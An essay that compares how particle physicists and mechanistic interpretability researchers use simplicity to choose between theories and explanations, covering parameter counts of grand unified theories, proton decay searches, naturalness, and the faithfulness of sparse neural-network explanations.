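# Simplicity as a guide to theories in particle physics and to explanations of neural networks

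## The claim about physics and the question it raises for interpretability

Scientists use simplicity as one criterion for choosing between theories, and particle physicists have relied on it more than most. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (Branahl, 2024) argues that it has repeatedly misled the search for physics beyond the Standard Model, the tested theory of the known elementary particles, largely because the meaning of "simple" kept changing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, also prefer simple explanations, which they call sparse, minimal or compact. Whether Branahl's criticism applies to them too depends on whether those words describe one property or several, and whether an explanation that scores well on them is more likely to be true.

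### The Standard Model and the search beyond it

Matter in the Standard Model consists of six quarks, which make up protons, neutrons and other particles, and six leptons, which include the electron and the neutrinos. Other particles carry forces. The photon carries electromagnetism, gluons carry the strong force that binds quarks together, and the W and Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The remaining particle is the Higgs boson. The model does not include gravity, the fourth force.

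The Standard Model is based on symmetries, which in physics are transformations that leave a system unchanged. It combines three groups of them, written SU(3) × SU(2) × U(1). Postulating these groups determines the form of the three forces. The masses of the particles and the strengths of the forces are free parameters, which experimenters have to measure because the theory does not predict them.

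Physicists have two motives for looking beyond the Standard Model. One is that the theory has gaps. It has no quantum account of gravity and no particle that could make up dark matter (the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies), and in its original form it gives neutrinos no mass, although they have some. The other is dissatisfaction with how the theory looks. Stephen Hawking, in a 2002 lecture that Branahl quotes, called it "ugly and ad hoc", partly because it depends on 24 numbers that nobody can derive from first principles. But having 24 free parameters does not put a theory in conflict with any observation. Branahl mainly criticizes research that starts from a complaint like Hawking's, and does not object to physicists trying to explain a phenomenon.

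Decades of work beyond the Standard Model have produced many proposals, none of them confirmed. In *When Beauty Gets in the Way of Science* (Nautilus, 2019), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder reported that the latest data from the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle collider, had again revealed nothing new. In her 2018 book, *Lost in Math*, she had already blamed the stagnation on what the Physics Today reviewer described as too much reliance on beauty as a guide to how the world works. Branahl takes up her criticism and adds what he finds missing from it, a careful distinction between the things physicists have meant by simplicity. He also concedes that the null results have other possible causes, such as the limited reach of accelerators, so they are not enough to show that relying on simplicity was a mistake.

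### Choosing between theories that fit the same data

Any finite set of measurements fits more than one theory. For example, five points that lie on a straight line also lie on infinitely many wavy curves, and the points aren't enough to determine which is right. Most people choose the straight line, following a rule usually called Occam's razor. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such theories "theory choice". Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed five criteria for it: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning success with facts that the theory's builders did not have.

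One can follow that rule because the line is easier to work with, or because one believes it is more likely to be true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that when a theory derives many facts from a few principles, its tidiness is a practical reason to accept it but no reason to think it true. The bolder belief that simplicity makes a theory more likely to be true can lead research astray, because it treats simplicity as evidence. A sixth measurement, taken between two of the old points, would provide actual evidence. No such measurement has favoured any candidate for physics beyond the Standard Model, and Branahl names this lack as a central reason why physicists fall back on simplicity.

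Interpretability also has rival explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply the philosophy of theory choice to the field. They begin with a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same network that both seemed valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

### What interpretability researchers try to explain

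A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes in turning an input into an output, so they differ from input to input. A neuron is a unit with a single activation. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a list of a thousand activations, which one can picture as a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

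A researcher can read every weight in a neural network exactly, repeat any computation, and change any number halfway through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist being able to see every subatomic particle with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Yet someone with the full list of weights can reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and still not understand what it has learned. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, similarly object that a neuron-by-neuron description is accurate but far too long, and built from parts that have no single role. The weights are also not unique, as Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Reordering the neurons, or scaling up the weights into a neuron and scaling down the weights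 out of it to match, gives a different list of weights that computes the same function.

An explanation of a network therefore has to be shorter than the network. Because interpretability requires brevity, the preference for it is easier to defend here than Hawking's wish for fewer parameters. But brevity is not sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

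The obvious way to shorten the account would be to give each neuron a label. This fails because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers have turned instead to features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in the space of activations that goes along with some concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it. Most methods make the narrower assumption that a feature is a direction in that space. The activations h(x) for an input x are then approximately a weighted sum,

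h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on this input. Nobody can read the directions off the weights. Researchers posit them, much as physicists posit particles, and then look for evidence.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three features. Their activations form a plane, which has room for three directions at 120 degrees to one another, one for each feature. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the measurements along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative numbers to zero removes the error. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength. The packing works as long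 as few features are active at once, which is one reason to look for explanations that use few features per input. A space of a thousand dimensions has very many almost perpendicular directions, and the interference between any two of them is much smaller.

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which neurons came to respond to unrelated features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They add that feature-extraction methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

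Researchers look for circuits to describe what a network does with the features it represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, on the researcher's account, produces a given behaviour. A well-known one involves two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some lines later, "Harry" again. The first head attaches to "Potter" the information that "Harry" came before it. At the later "Harry", the second head locates this information and makes "Potter" a more probable next word.

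The standard test of such an account is ablation, in which the researcher removes a part, or replaces its activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, and checks whether the output changes. A change shows that the part mattered, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it didn't. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, consider two components that push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so a careless researcher would discard them, even though removing either one alone changes the output.

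This work often describes good explanations as sparse, minimal or compact. A sparse explanation accounts for each input with few active features. A minimal explanation has no unnecessary parts. A compact explanation is short when written out in full.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

Many algorithms sort a list, and all of them return the same result, so no one can tell from the output alone which algorithm ran. Olah uses this example to distinguish two properties of an explanation of a neural network. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness to the extent that it reproduces the network's outputs, and mechanistic faithfulness to the extent that it describes the computation the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second property explanatory faithfulness and define it more precisely. Under their definition, the intermediate values in the explanation must closely match the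 network's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs.

Olah built a small case in which the sparser explanation of a network is the wrong one. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It needs two features for each place in the list, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. He then trained a transcoder, a second network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input using its own features, with a penalty on having many features active. On varied data the transcoder recovered the right features. But when one input, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up about 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that detected exactly that input and produced the whole answer. Nothing in the original network corresponds to this feature. The feature lowers the penalty because it handles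 the repeated input alone, where the true mechanism uses three features. Olah offers the result as a preliminary note about a toy problem. It shows that a preference for sparsity can create a false feature, but not how often this happens in large models.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case as a thought experiment. For each training input, one invents a component that produces the network's output on that input and declares all the other components irrelevant to it. The result is a giant lookup table that matches the network on every training input with only one active component at a time. One could build it without looking inside the network, and it would be useless on any new input.

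Their remedy is a stricter ablation test. If an explanation names the parts that matter on some input, removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. The lookup table fails because components made up for other inputs spoil the answer when some of them are left in. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with 67 million parameters to pass this test, then used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination of removals. They measured the damage by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so a longer search still breaks the decomposition. They doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit faint noise in parts that rarely affect the output. They have no settled answer to how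 much robustness is enough, so mechanistic faithfulness is in practice a matter of degree.

### Four conditions for inheriting the problem

Interpretability would have inherited the trouble that Branahl finds in physics if four things were true of it together:

1. One word, such as "simple" or "sparse", covers several measures.
2. The measures rank rival explanations differently.
3. The measure that researchers prefer changes over time.
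4. Researchers take a good score as a sign of truth without an independent check.

Using one word for several measures does no harm while the measures agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three meanings of "simplicity": the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They warn that these may rank explanations differently. The lookup table shows how far two measures can diverge. It uses one component per input, the fewest possible, but its full description grows with every new training example. Measures can also agree. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of transcoder, each with its standard training, their method did better on all three of the ways they counted active parts. So whether the measures conflict has to be established case by case.

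A criterion can build up a track record only if it keeps its meaning over time, a property Branahl calls metatheoretical permanence. Interpretability is young, but its measures of simplicity have already changed somewhat. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues judged a component's simplicity by its rank, roughly the number of independent directions it works with. By April 2026, a partly overlapping team had fixed the rank at one and added a penalty on how often a component is active, because they had seen signs that single rank-one components were doing two unrelated jobs. They say they still lack a general measure of a component's simplicity. This change looks more like ordinary technical progress than the kind of shift in taste Branahl describes, because it was made in response to a failure of the old measure.

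The most important question is whether researchers treat a good simplicity score as evidence that an explanation is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the properties that reliably indicate truth. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They first require each part of an explanation to be faithful up to a threshold that the user sets, then prefer the most concise explanation among those that pass. This requirement guards against simple but unfaithful explanations only if it tests the mechanism as well as the outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a toy model with a known answer in which the explanatory tool rewrote several successive steps as a sum of single steps, and the outputs still matched. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally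 that a stronger sparsity penalty may make features look cleaner while discarding information that a causally faithful account needs.

Some philosophers would reject talk of truth here. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is close to van Fraassen's view that simplicity makes a theory more useful but no more likely to be true, and a researcher who held to it consistently would never mistake simplicity for evidence. Olah wants explanations to be faithful to the network's mechanisms as well as useful. He thinks a lack of simplicity makes a network harder to understand, whereas a lack of faithfulness defeats the purpose of the work.

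## Counting particles, parameters and principles in physics

A physicist who calls one theory simpler than another may be counting kinds of entity, free parameters, terms in the equations or starting principles. Each of these counts has had distinguished supporters, but in particle physics they often give different results for which theory is simpler.

### What physicists have counted

In its medieval form, Ockham's razor is the rule that an explanation should assume no more entities than it needs. Krakauer's *The Unstable Foundations of Simplicity* traces the modern scientific view of simplicity to Newton, who wrote that "more is in vain when less will serve". The rule does not specify what to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* give the example of a lawn that could have been damaged by twelve rabbits or by one deer and three rabbits. The first explanation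 assumes more animals but fewer kinds of animal.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael would count degrees of freedom, the ways in which a system can vary independently. Her *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* describes a desk toy with seven balls on rods. Listing the balls' positions takes 21 numbers, but only four parts of the toy move independently, and a model with four moving parts reproduces every motion anyone has seen. She defends the smaller number without assuming that nature is simple. Her reason is that a model with a fifth moving part would allow motions for which nobody has evidence.

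Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed in the 1920s that a simple equation is one with few adjustable constants. Hawking relied on this idea when he complained about the 24 numbers in the Standard Model. It also fits some of the history of astronomy, since Copernicus's system had fewer free parameters than Ptolemy's, and Kepler's had fewer still.

Others have judged simplicity by the form of the equations. The philosopher James McAllister suggested that low powers are simpler than high ones, and whole numbers simpler than other numbers. Ernst Mach wanted science to cover all the facts with the least mental effort. Physicists admired Paul Dirac's equation for the electron partly because it is short, although Dirac advised theorists to choose beauty over simplicity when the two conflict.

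A theory's form is an unreliable guide to its simplicity, because almost any theory can be written briefly. In *Simplicity*, Maxwell (2000) retells Richard Feynman's example of a universe with a million million unrelated laws. One of them, F = ma, can be rewritten as A₁ = 0, where A₁ = (F − ma)². If we rewrite the other laws in the same way and add up all the squared terms to get A, the single equation A = 0 states every law, but the universe is no simpler. Maxwell also objects to counting constants, because their number likewise depends on how one writes the theory.

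The remaining conception of simplicity counts first principles. Leibniz hoped to simplify physics through general principles such as continuity and conservation, whereas Newton had simplified it with one law of gravity that applies everywhere. Einstein's theory of gravity is harder to write down and solve than Newton's, yet many physicists consider it simpler because so much follows from a few principles. In particle physics today, the principles are mostly symmetries, so by this count the simplest theory is the one in which the most follows from a single symmetry.

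### Branahl's distinctions

Branahl separates two kinds of demand for simplicity in physics. Contextual simplicity means preferring the simpler of rival theories that explain the same facts. Idealized simplicity is the wish for a simpler theory even when the existing one fits and has no simpler rival. Hawking's complaint is of the idealized kind, because in half a century nobody has found a simpler theory that explains what the Standard Model explains. Branahl considers contextual simplicity a helpful rule and idealized simplicity an unjustified hope.

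It isn't always obvious which kind of simplicity motivates a theory. A grand unified theory derives the three forces of the Standard Model from one symmetry group, which looks like idealized simplicity. Such theories also explain why electric charges come in multiples of a third of the electron's, for which the Standard Model gives no deeper reason. The grand unified theory based on the group SU(5) places particles in sets whose charges must add up to zero. One set contains the electron, with charge −1, the neutrino, with charge 0, and the antidown quark in three varieties called colours. Each antidown quark must therefore have charge +⅓, which is the observed value. Branahl accepts this as a physical reason to look for unification and, unlike Hossenfelder, regards the search as benign as long as the candidates can be tested.

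He also revises an older distinction. In *On Simple Theories of a Complex World* (1966), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine weighed the simplicity of a theory against the simplicity of the world it describes. The usual example is Neptune. When astronomers found other planets off course, they could either posit another planet or change the laws of motion. Positing the planet made the solar system more complicated but kept mechanics simple. Quine also warned that simple hypotheses can seem better confirmed than they are, partly because scientists allow them larger deviations from the data.

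Branahl argues that particle physicists can't cleanly separate adding entities from changing laws. Astronomers could add Neptune without changing the laws of mechanics, but a new elementary particle has to fit into the mathematics of the theory, often through a new symmetry, which usually requires more new particles. He therefore distinguishes an ontology of information, the list of particles and their properties, from an ontology of relation, the set of symmetries and interactions that connect them.

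A theory's symmetry group determines exactly how many force carriers it has. An SU(n) group has n² − 1 force carriers, and an SO(n) group has n(n − 1)/2. In the Standard Model, SU(3) therefore has 8 and SU(2) has 3, while U(1) has 1. These twelve are the eight gluons, the two W bosons, the Z boson and the photon. SU(5) has 24 force carriers and SO(10) has 45, so replacing the three groups with either one reduces the number of principles but adds particles.

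Physicists also praise theories for being symmetric, elegant or inevitable, and Branahl reduces all three to simplicity. A symmetry reduces the information needed to describe a system, so he treats symmetric theories as simple in a mathematically defined sense. He describes elegance as what physicists feel when a simple premise turns out to have many unexpected consequences, such as the black holes and expanding universe that followed from general relativity. Inevitability is the impression that nothing in a theory could be different. Steven Weinberg compared it to hearing a sonnet in which one would not change a word. Branahl considers this impression harmless because the symmetry groups do determine the form of the forces.

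This reduction depends on taking simplicity to mean few principles. A more symmetric theory can have many more particles, as SO(10) does. Elegance also involves surprise, which depends on what the physicist expected. Branahl has shown that the four words are related, but they do not all refer to one measurable quantity.

### Scoring the Standard Model and its rivals

Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the SU(5) theory in 1974. SO(10) is a larger group that contains SU(5). Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a partner with a different spin, or built-in angular momentum. The minimal supersymmetric extension of the Standard Model adds these partners and a second set of Higgs fields.

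Published parameter counts for the Standard Model differ because physicists include different things. The usual core has 18 parameters:

- three strengths of the forces
- six quark masses
- three masses for the electron and its two heavier relatives
- four numbers for how quarks of different types mix
- two numbers for the Higgs field.

The strong force adds an angle, which experiments show is very close to zero, bringing the total to 19. Massive neutrinos add three masses, three mixing angles and one further angle called a phase, or three phases if neutrinos are their own antiparticles. The total can therefore be as high as 28. One way to get Hawking's 24 is to add the three neutrino masses and three mixing angles to the core 18 parameters.

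Parameter counts for the supersymmetric extension vary even more. Branahl gives up to 105, while Haber (2013), in *Supersymmetry Theory Review*, gives 124. Both are right, because Branahl counts only the new parameters and Haber also includes the 19 already in the Standard Model. Aulakh, Bajc and colleagues, in *The minimal supersymmetric grand unified theory*, count only 26, including those for neutrino masses. They leave out the supersymmetry-breaking terms, which make the partner particles heavier than the known ones, arguing that every supersymmetric theory needs them. That is reasonable for comparing supersymmetric theories with one another. But without these terms each partner would have the same mass as its known counterpart, and experimenters would have found the partners long ago.

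The table below applies these conventions to specific versions of each theory. Quarks and leptons come in three generations, which are copies that differ in mass, and the table counts only one. It counts each colour separately, as well as the left-handed and right-handed forms of a particle. Higgs components are the real numbers needed to specify the Higgs fields at one point in space. Only the parameter count of 124 includes the strong-force angle.

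| Theory | Matter states per generation | Higgs components | Force carriers | Symmetry groups for the forces | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Model | 15 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 18; 27 with neutrino masses |
| Minimal supersymmetric extension | 15, plus partners | 8 | 12, plus partners | 3, plus supersymmetry | 26 with neutrino masses but no breaking terms; 124 with breaking terms but massless neutrinos |
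| SU(5), original | 15 | 34 | 24 | 1 | 22, with massless neutrinos |
| SU(5), supersymmetric | 15, plus partners | 68 or more | 24, plus partners | 1, plus supersymmetry | 30 to 39 with neutrino masses but no breaking terms |
| SO(10), supersymmetric | 16, plus partners | 944 | 45, plus partners | 1, plus supersymmetry | 26 with neutrino masses but no breaking terms |

The count of 22 parameters for the original SU(5) theory comes from equations in *A Parameter Space Exploration of the Minimal SU(5) Unification* (Doršner, Džaferović-Mašić and Saad, 2021). Those equations describe an enlarged version of the theory. Removing the added fields leaves one force strength, twelve numbers for the masses and mixing of matter, and nine for the Higgs fields.

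Aulakh and colleagues published totals of 33, 39 and 42 parameters for the supersymmetric SU(5) theory, depending on how the neutrinos get their masses. Each total is three too high because it includes phases that can be removed by redefining the fields, which changes no prediction. Aulakh and colleagues removed one phase from the up-quark couplings by redefining a Higgs field, but redefining the matter fields as well removes two more, and a third once neutrinos have mass. Their starting total of 21, for massless neutrinos, should therefore be 19. Melfo and Senjanović also report 21 in *Supersymmetric Grand Unification*, but they leave out the force strength and keep a phase that Aulakh and colleagues removed. The corrections don't affect any ranking in the table.

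SU(5) has one symmetry group where the Standard Model has three, but it has 24 force carriers to the Standard Model's 12. More surprisingly, it also has more free parameters, 22 compared with 18. Unification replaces three force strengths with one and removes one parameter from the description of matter, but the Higgs fields that break the large symmetry down to the observed one need nine parameters where the Standard Model needs two. A defender of SU(5) could reply that many of the extra parameters concern particles too heavy for any collider to produce. The theory does have fewer free parameters for the masses and mixing of quarks and charged leptons.

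The ranking of SU(5) and SO(10) also depends on what is counted. SU(5) is the smaller group, with fewer force carriers, fewer matter states and far fewer Higgs components, but the supersymmetric SO(10) theory needs fewer parameters. Aulakh and colleagues note that calling the larger theory simpler might look like a contradiction, and they answer with a precedent from the early 1970s, when Georgi and Glashow tried to describe the weak and electromagnetic forces with the group SO(3). SO(3) is smaller than the Standard Model's SU(2) × U(1), yet the resulting theory had many more parameters. Aulakh and colleagues define minimality as economy of parameters and see no valid reason to fear large sets of fields.

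Physicists who agree on the symmetry group SO(10) still disagree about which version of the theory is simplest. Melfo and Senjanović describe two schools of thought. One prefers small sets of Higgs fields and accepts many extra terms in the equations, while the other prefers few terms and accepts large sets of fields.

The supersymmetric extension moves from one end of the parameter ranking to the other when breaking terms are added. Without them it has 26 parameters, one fewer than the Standard Model with massive neutrinos, because supersymmetry fixes the strength with which the Higgs fields act on themselves. With breaking terms it has more than four times as many as the Standard Model. *Supersymmetric Grand Unification*, a lecture text, reduces the new parameters to five by placing the theory inside SU(5) and making particular assumptions about gravity. *Flavour in SU(5) Finite Grand Unified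 Models* (2024) similarly starts with 89 free parameters, gets to 33 by requiring certain infinities to cancel, and ends at 12 after further conditions. Each of those conditions is an extra assumption, so these models reduce the number of parameters by adding principles.

One could try to replace these separate counts with a single score. Cacciapaglia, Kollias and colleagues (2025), in *Selection toolkit for standard and non-standard GUTs*, rank theories by the free energy of a hot gas of their particles. With d force carriers and n matter states over all generations, the score is

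f = d + ⅞n.

The factor ⅞ comes from the different way heat is distributed among matter particles, so it is not a matter of taste. With three generations, SU(5) scores 24 + ⅞ × 45 = 63.4 and SO(10) scores 45 + ⅞ × 48 = 87. These are the two lowest scores among the theories examined that have a single symmetry group. The same formula gives the Standard Model an even lower score, 12 + ⅞ × 45 = 51.4, but the requirement of a single group, imposed at the start, excludes it from the ranking.

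Cacciapaglia and colleagues also tried a second physical measure, which counts a force carrier about eleven times as heavily as a matter state. A theory based on SU(4) then ranks ahead of SU(5), even though SU(4) cannot contain the Standard Model's symmetries. Neither measure accounts for why there are three generations, because a theory with no matter scores lowest, so they take the number of generations as given. Their scores are precise, but the result depends on which theories they admit and which physical quantity they choose.

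### How the simple proposals fared

The quark model is the best case for simplicity. By the early 1960s physicists knew a large and growing number of particles that respond to the strong force, and they considered them all elementary. Murray Gell-Mann had found that these particles fall into regular patterns described by the group SU(3), a symmetry between types of particle that is distinct from the SU(3) of the strong force. In 1964 he explained the patterns by building the particles out of three quarks. The number of elementary particles fell and one principle organised them, so the proposal was simpler in both of Branahl's ontologies. Branahl suggests that the appeal of this simplicity may have strengthened physicists' confidence in quarks before experiments confirmed them.

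Gell-Mann found his symmetry in existing data, whereas physicists working on grand unified theories postulated theirs and then looked for evidence. Branahl thinks a symmetry is a weaker sign of truth when a theorist starts from it, and the quark model fits that view. The idea of a few constituents survived, but the original count of three quarks did not, because physicists later found three more types and each type comes in three colours.

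The Higgs boson is a more awkward success for simplicity. In the 1960s theorists needed to give the W and Z bosons mass without spoiling the symmetry that made their equations consistent. The simplest method used one Higgs doublet, a field with four components. The W and Z bosons absorb three of them, and the fourth appears as a new particle. In *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, Mättig and Stöltzner (2018) count one new parameter, the mass of that particle. The field also gives quarks and leptons their masses, but this adds no parameters, because the strengths of its interactions with them are fixed by masses that the theory already had to take from experiment. Rival proposals used two doublets, which produce five Higgs particles, or built the Higgs boson from smaller constituents.

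Physicists announced the discovery of a Higgs boson in July 2012. The minimal version of the theory, with a single doublet, has passed every test so far, although a second doublet with heavier particles remains possible. Critics had called the Higgs mechanism ad hoc soon after its invention, because it brought a new concept into physics solely to generate masses and did not predict the masses of quarks and leptons. When Mättig and Stöltzner surveyed particle physicists in autumn 2011, respondents were undecided about whether the Standard Model's Higgs boson would be found. Counting particles or parameters favoured the right theory, although its additional concept had counted against it.

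The original SU(5) theory failed because of a clear prediction. Twelve of its force carriers are new, and they can turn quarks into leptons. The University of Jena's *Grand unification* sets out the consequence. An up quark and a down quark inside a proton can become an anti-up quark and a positron, the electron's antiparticle. The anti-up quark joins the remaining up quark to form a neutral pion, and the proton has decayed. A rough formula for its lifetime is

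τ ≈ M⁴ / (α²m⁵),

where M is the mass of the new carriers, α the strength of the unified force and m the proton's mass, in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant equal one. If M is 5 × 10¹⁴ times the energy unit GeV (the proton's mass is about 1 GeV) and α is 1/40, the lifetime comes to about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Detailed calculations for the original theory gave roughly 10²⁹ to 10³¹ years.

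Physicists can test such a lifetime by watching a great many protons. In the 1980s, detectors, chiefly IMB in the United States, ruled out the original theory in this way. Super-Kamiokande, a later detector that holds 50,000 tonnes of water under a mountain in Japan, has tightened the limit. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (Takenaka, Abe and colleagues, 2020) used 27,200 tonnes of this water, which contain about 9 × 10³³ protons. If protons lived for 10³¹ years on average, about 900 would decay every year. The search found no decay into a positron and a neutral pion in data from 1996 to 2018. It put the lifetime for this decay above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years at 90 per cent confidence, more than two thousand times the upper end of the prediction. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (Abe, Abe and colleagues, 2026) later looked for decays with two pions and found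 one candidate of each type, about what background events would produce.

The original theory has other faults. The three forces do not reach the same strength at any energy, neutrinos have no mass, and the predicted relation between the masses of down-type quarks and charged leptons is badly wrong for the two lighter generations. Doršner and colleagues fix all three with one additional set of Higgs fields and one additional set of matter fields with its mirror image. Their theory uses 18 real parameters and 14 phases to describe the matter particles. *Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (2024) instead keeps the original fields and adds extra terms to the equations, which also works but leaves the predicted proton lifetime close to the experimental limit. Melfo and Senjanović found the supersymmetric version no better. Its original form "fails badly", and their attempt to correct the masses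 with extra terms added 72 parameters.

This failure counts against the idea that the theory with the fewest groups is likely to be true, but not against every use of simplicity. Doršner and colleagues give the usual reason for working on simple theories, that they make sharper predictions and are easier to test. The 1974 theory did well by that standard, because its predictions gave experimenters something specific to look for and they were able to rule it out. A physicist can choose to test the simplest theory first without believing that it is the most probable.

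The original Standard Model made the simplest assumption about neutrinos. It included only left-handed ones, which therefore had no mass. This saves one matter state per generation and at least seven parameters, and for decades it was compatible with everything physicists had measured. By the late 1990s, experiments had shown that neutrinos change type as they travel, which requires mass. Counting particles and counting parameters had therefore both favoured the wrong answer. The largest-symmetry conception of simplicity did better, because the sixteenth matter state in SO(10) is a right-handed neutrino, and theorists were using such neutrinos in 1979 to explain why neutrino masses are so small. But this doesn't confirm SO(10), since one can add right-handed neutrinos to the Standard Model without unifying any forces.

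### Testing the argument from changing meanings

Branahl blames the poor record on simplicity's lack of metatheoretical permanence, or lasting meaning. He argues that physicists trust mathematics because it has worked repeatedly in the same role. Simplicity has no comparable history, because Newton and Leibniz disagreed about what it meant, as Democritus and Plato had before them. Particle physicists once hoped for few particles and parameters but now hope for few principles, and he expects this might change again within years.

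He relies here on McAllister's *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), which argues that scientists' aesthetic ideals change as their community comes to value the features of its successful theories. Because taste follows success with a delay, a theory that breaks with the old pattern can look ugly at first even if it is right. The reception of the Higgs mechanism fits this description fairly well.

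The historical premise is only partly convincing. Newton and Leibniz were contemporaries, so their disagreement shows that simplicity had several meanings at one time, not that one meaning replaced another. Hossenfelder, who shares Branahl's distrust of beauty, wrote on her blog Backreaction (2018) that physicists largely agree about what beauty means and argue about whether particular theories have it. In her example, the multiverse, they dispute whether dropping an assumption simplifies a theory if they have to restore it later to describe what we observe. But the dispute over SO(10) supports Branahl on simplicity, because physicists in the same specialty were minimizing different things at the same time.

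The inference from changing meanings to unreliability has a larger problem. If "simple" changes its meaning, the word has no single track record, but each of its meanings can still have one. "Few free parameters" means much the same now as it did to Jeffreys and Wrinch, apart from the conventions about what to include, and one can check how often the theory with fewer parameters won. Branahl's argument does show that the track record of one meaning can't be used to support another. For example, the success of the quark model, which reduced the number of particles, doesn't support a theory that reduces the number of symmetry groups and doubles the number of force carriers.

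A guiding principle can also fail when its meaning is fixed. As Branahl stresses, symmetry has had a precise mathematical definition throughout the search for physics beyond the Standard Model. The highly symmetric theories remain unconfirmed, and a shift in meaning can't explain their failure. Branahl also predicts, from the history of physics, that theories will probably never again be as simple as they are today. That prediction requires a measure of simplicity that applies equally to Newton's physics and to the Standard Model, but his argument about permanence rules out such a measure.

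Maxwell, writing more than twenty years earlier, accepted that notions of simplicity change but proposed that a permanent idea lies behind them, that one unchanging kind of law governs everything. In his view, physicists' successive pictures of the world, from hard corpuscles to fields to quantum fields, are all attempts to make this idea precise. He counts a theory as simpler if, together with the rest of fundamental physics, it comes closer to this unity. Simplicity depends on the content of the laws and not on how they are written, so rewriting them as Feynman's A = 0 does not make them simpler.

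This answers the objection that simplicity has no lasting meaning, but it doesn't make simplicity a reliable guide. Maxwell lists eight ways in which a theory can lack unity, so theories may still rank differently on different items. Where his criterion ranks theories clearly, it favours a single unified force over the Standard Model's three separate ones. Physicists had the same preference in 1974, and it led them to the original SU(5) theory. Searches for proton decay ruled that theory out in the following decade.

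## Naturalness and the search for supersymmetric particles

Supersymmetry alone does not determine how heavy the partners of the known particles are, so it makes no prediction as definite as the proton lifetime in the original SU(5) theory. Physicists who expected to find these superpartners at the Large Hadron Collider also relied on naturalness, the requirement that a theory not depend on finely adjusted parameters. Branahl thinks naturalness has probably shaped the search for new physics more than any other criterion, and he relates it to idealized simplicity, the wish for a simpler theory even when the existing one fits. So whether simplicity misled particle physics depends a good deal on whether naturalness is a kind of simplicity.

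### Three meanings of naturalness

In *What Naturalness Measures*, Profumo (2026) distinguishes three ideas called "naturalness": a statement about symmetry, a statement about how low-energy physics relates to high-energy physics, and a number.

In 1979, Gerard 't Hooft proposed the symmetry criterion, which allows a parameter to be very small only if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetric. Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025) point out in *The life cycle of scientific principles* that 't Hooft offered this as a conjecture but also called it a "dogma" that physicists should follow. The electron's mass meets the criterion. If the mass were zero, the theory would gain a symmetry that treats the left-handed and right-handed forms of the electron independently. Quantum corrections, the changes to a particle's mass from its interactions with fluctuating fields, would then have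 to be zero too. The corrections are therefore proportional to the mass, so a small mass receives only a small correction.

The electron also shows what goes wrong without such protection. In classical physics, an electron's own electric field adds to its mass, and this addition grows without limit as the assumed radius shrinks. At a radius of 10⁻¹⁷ centimetres it exceeds 10 GeV, but the measured mass is about 0.0005 GeV, so some other contribution would have to cancel more than 99.99 per cent of the addition. Quantum theory removes the problem because fluctuations involving electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, cancel the large part. The remaining correction is less than a fifth of the electron's mass, even when the calculation extends to the energies at which gravity becomes strong.

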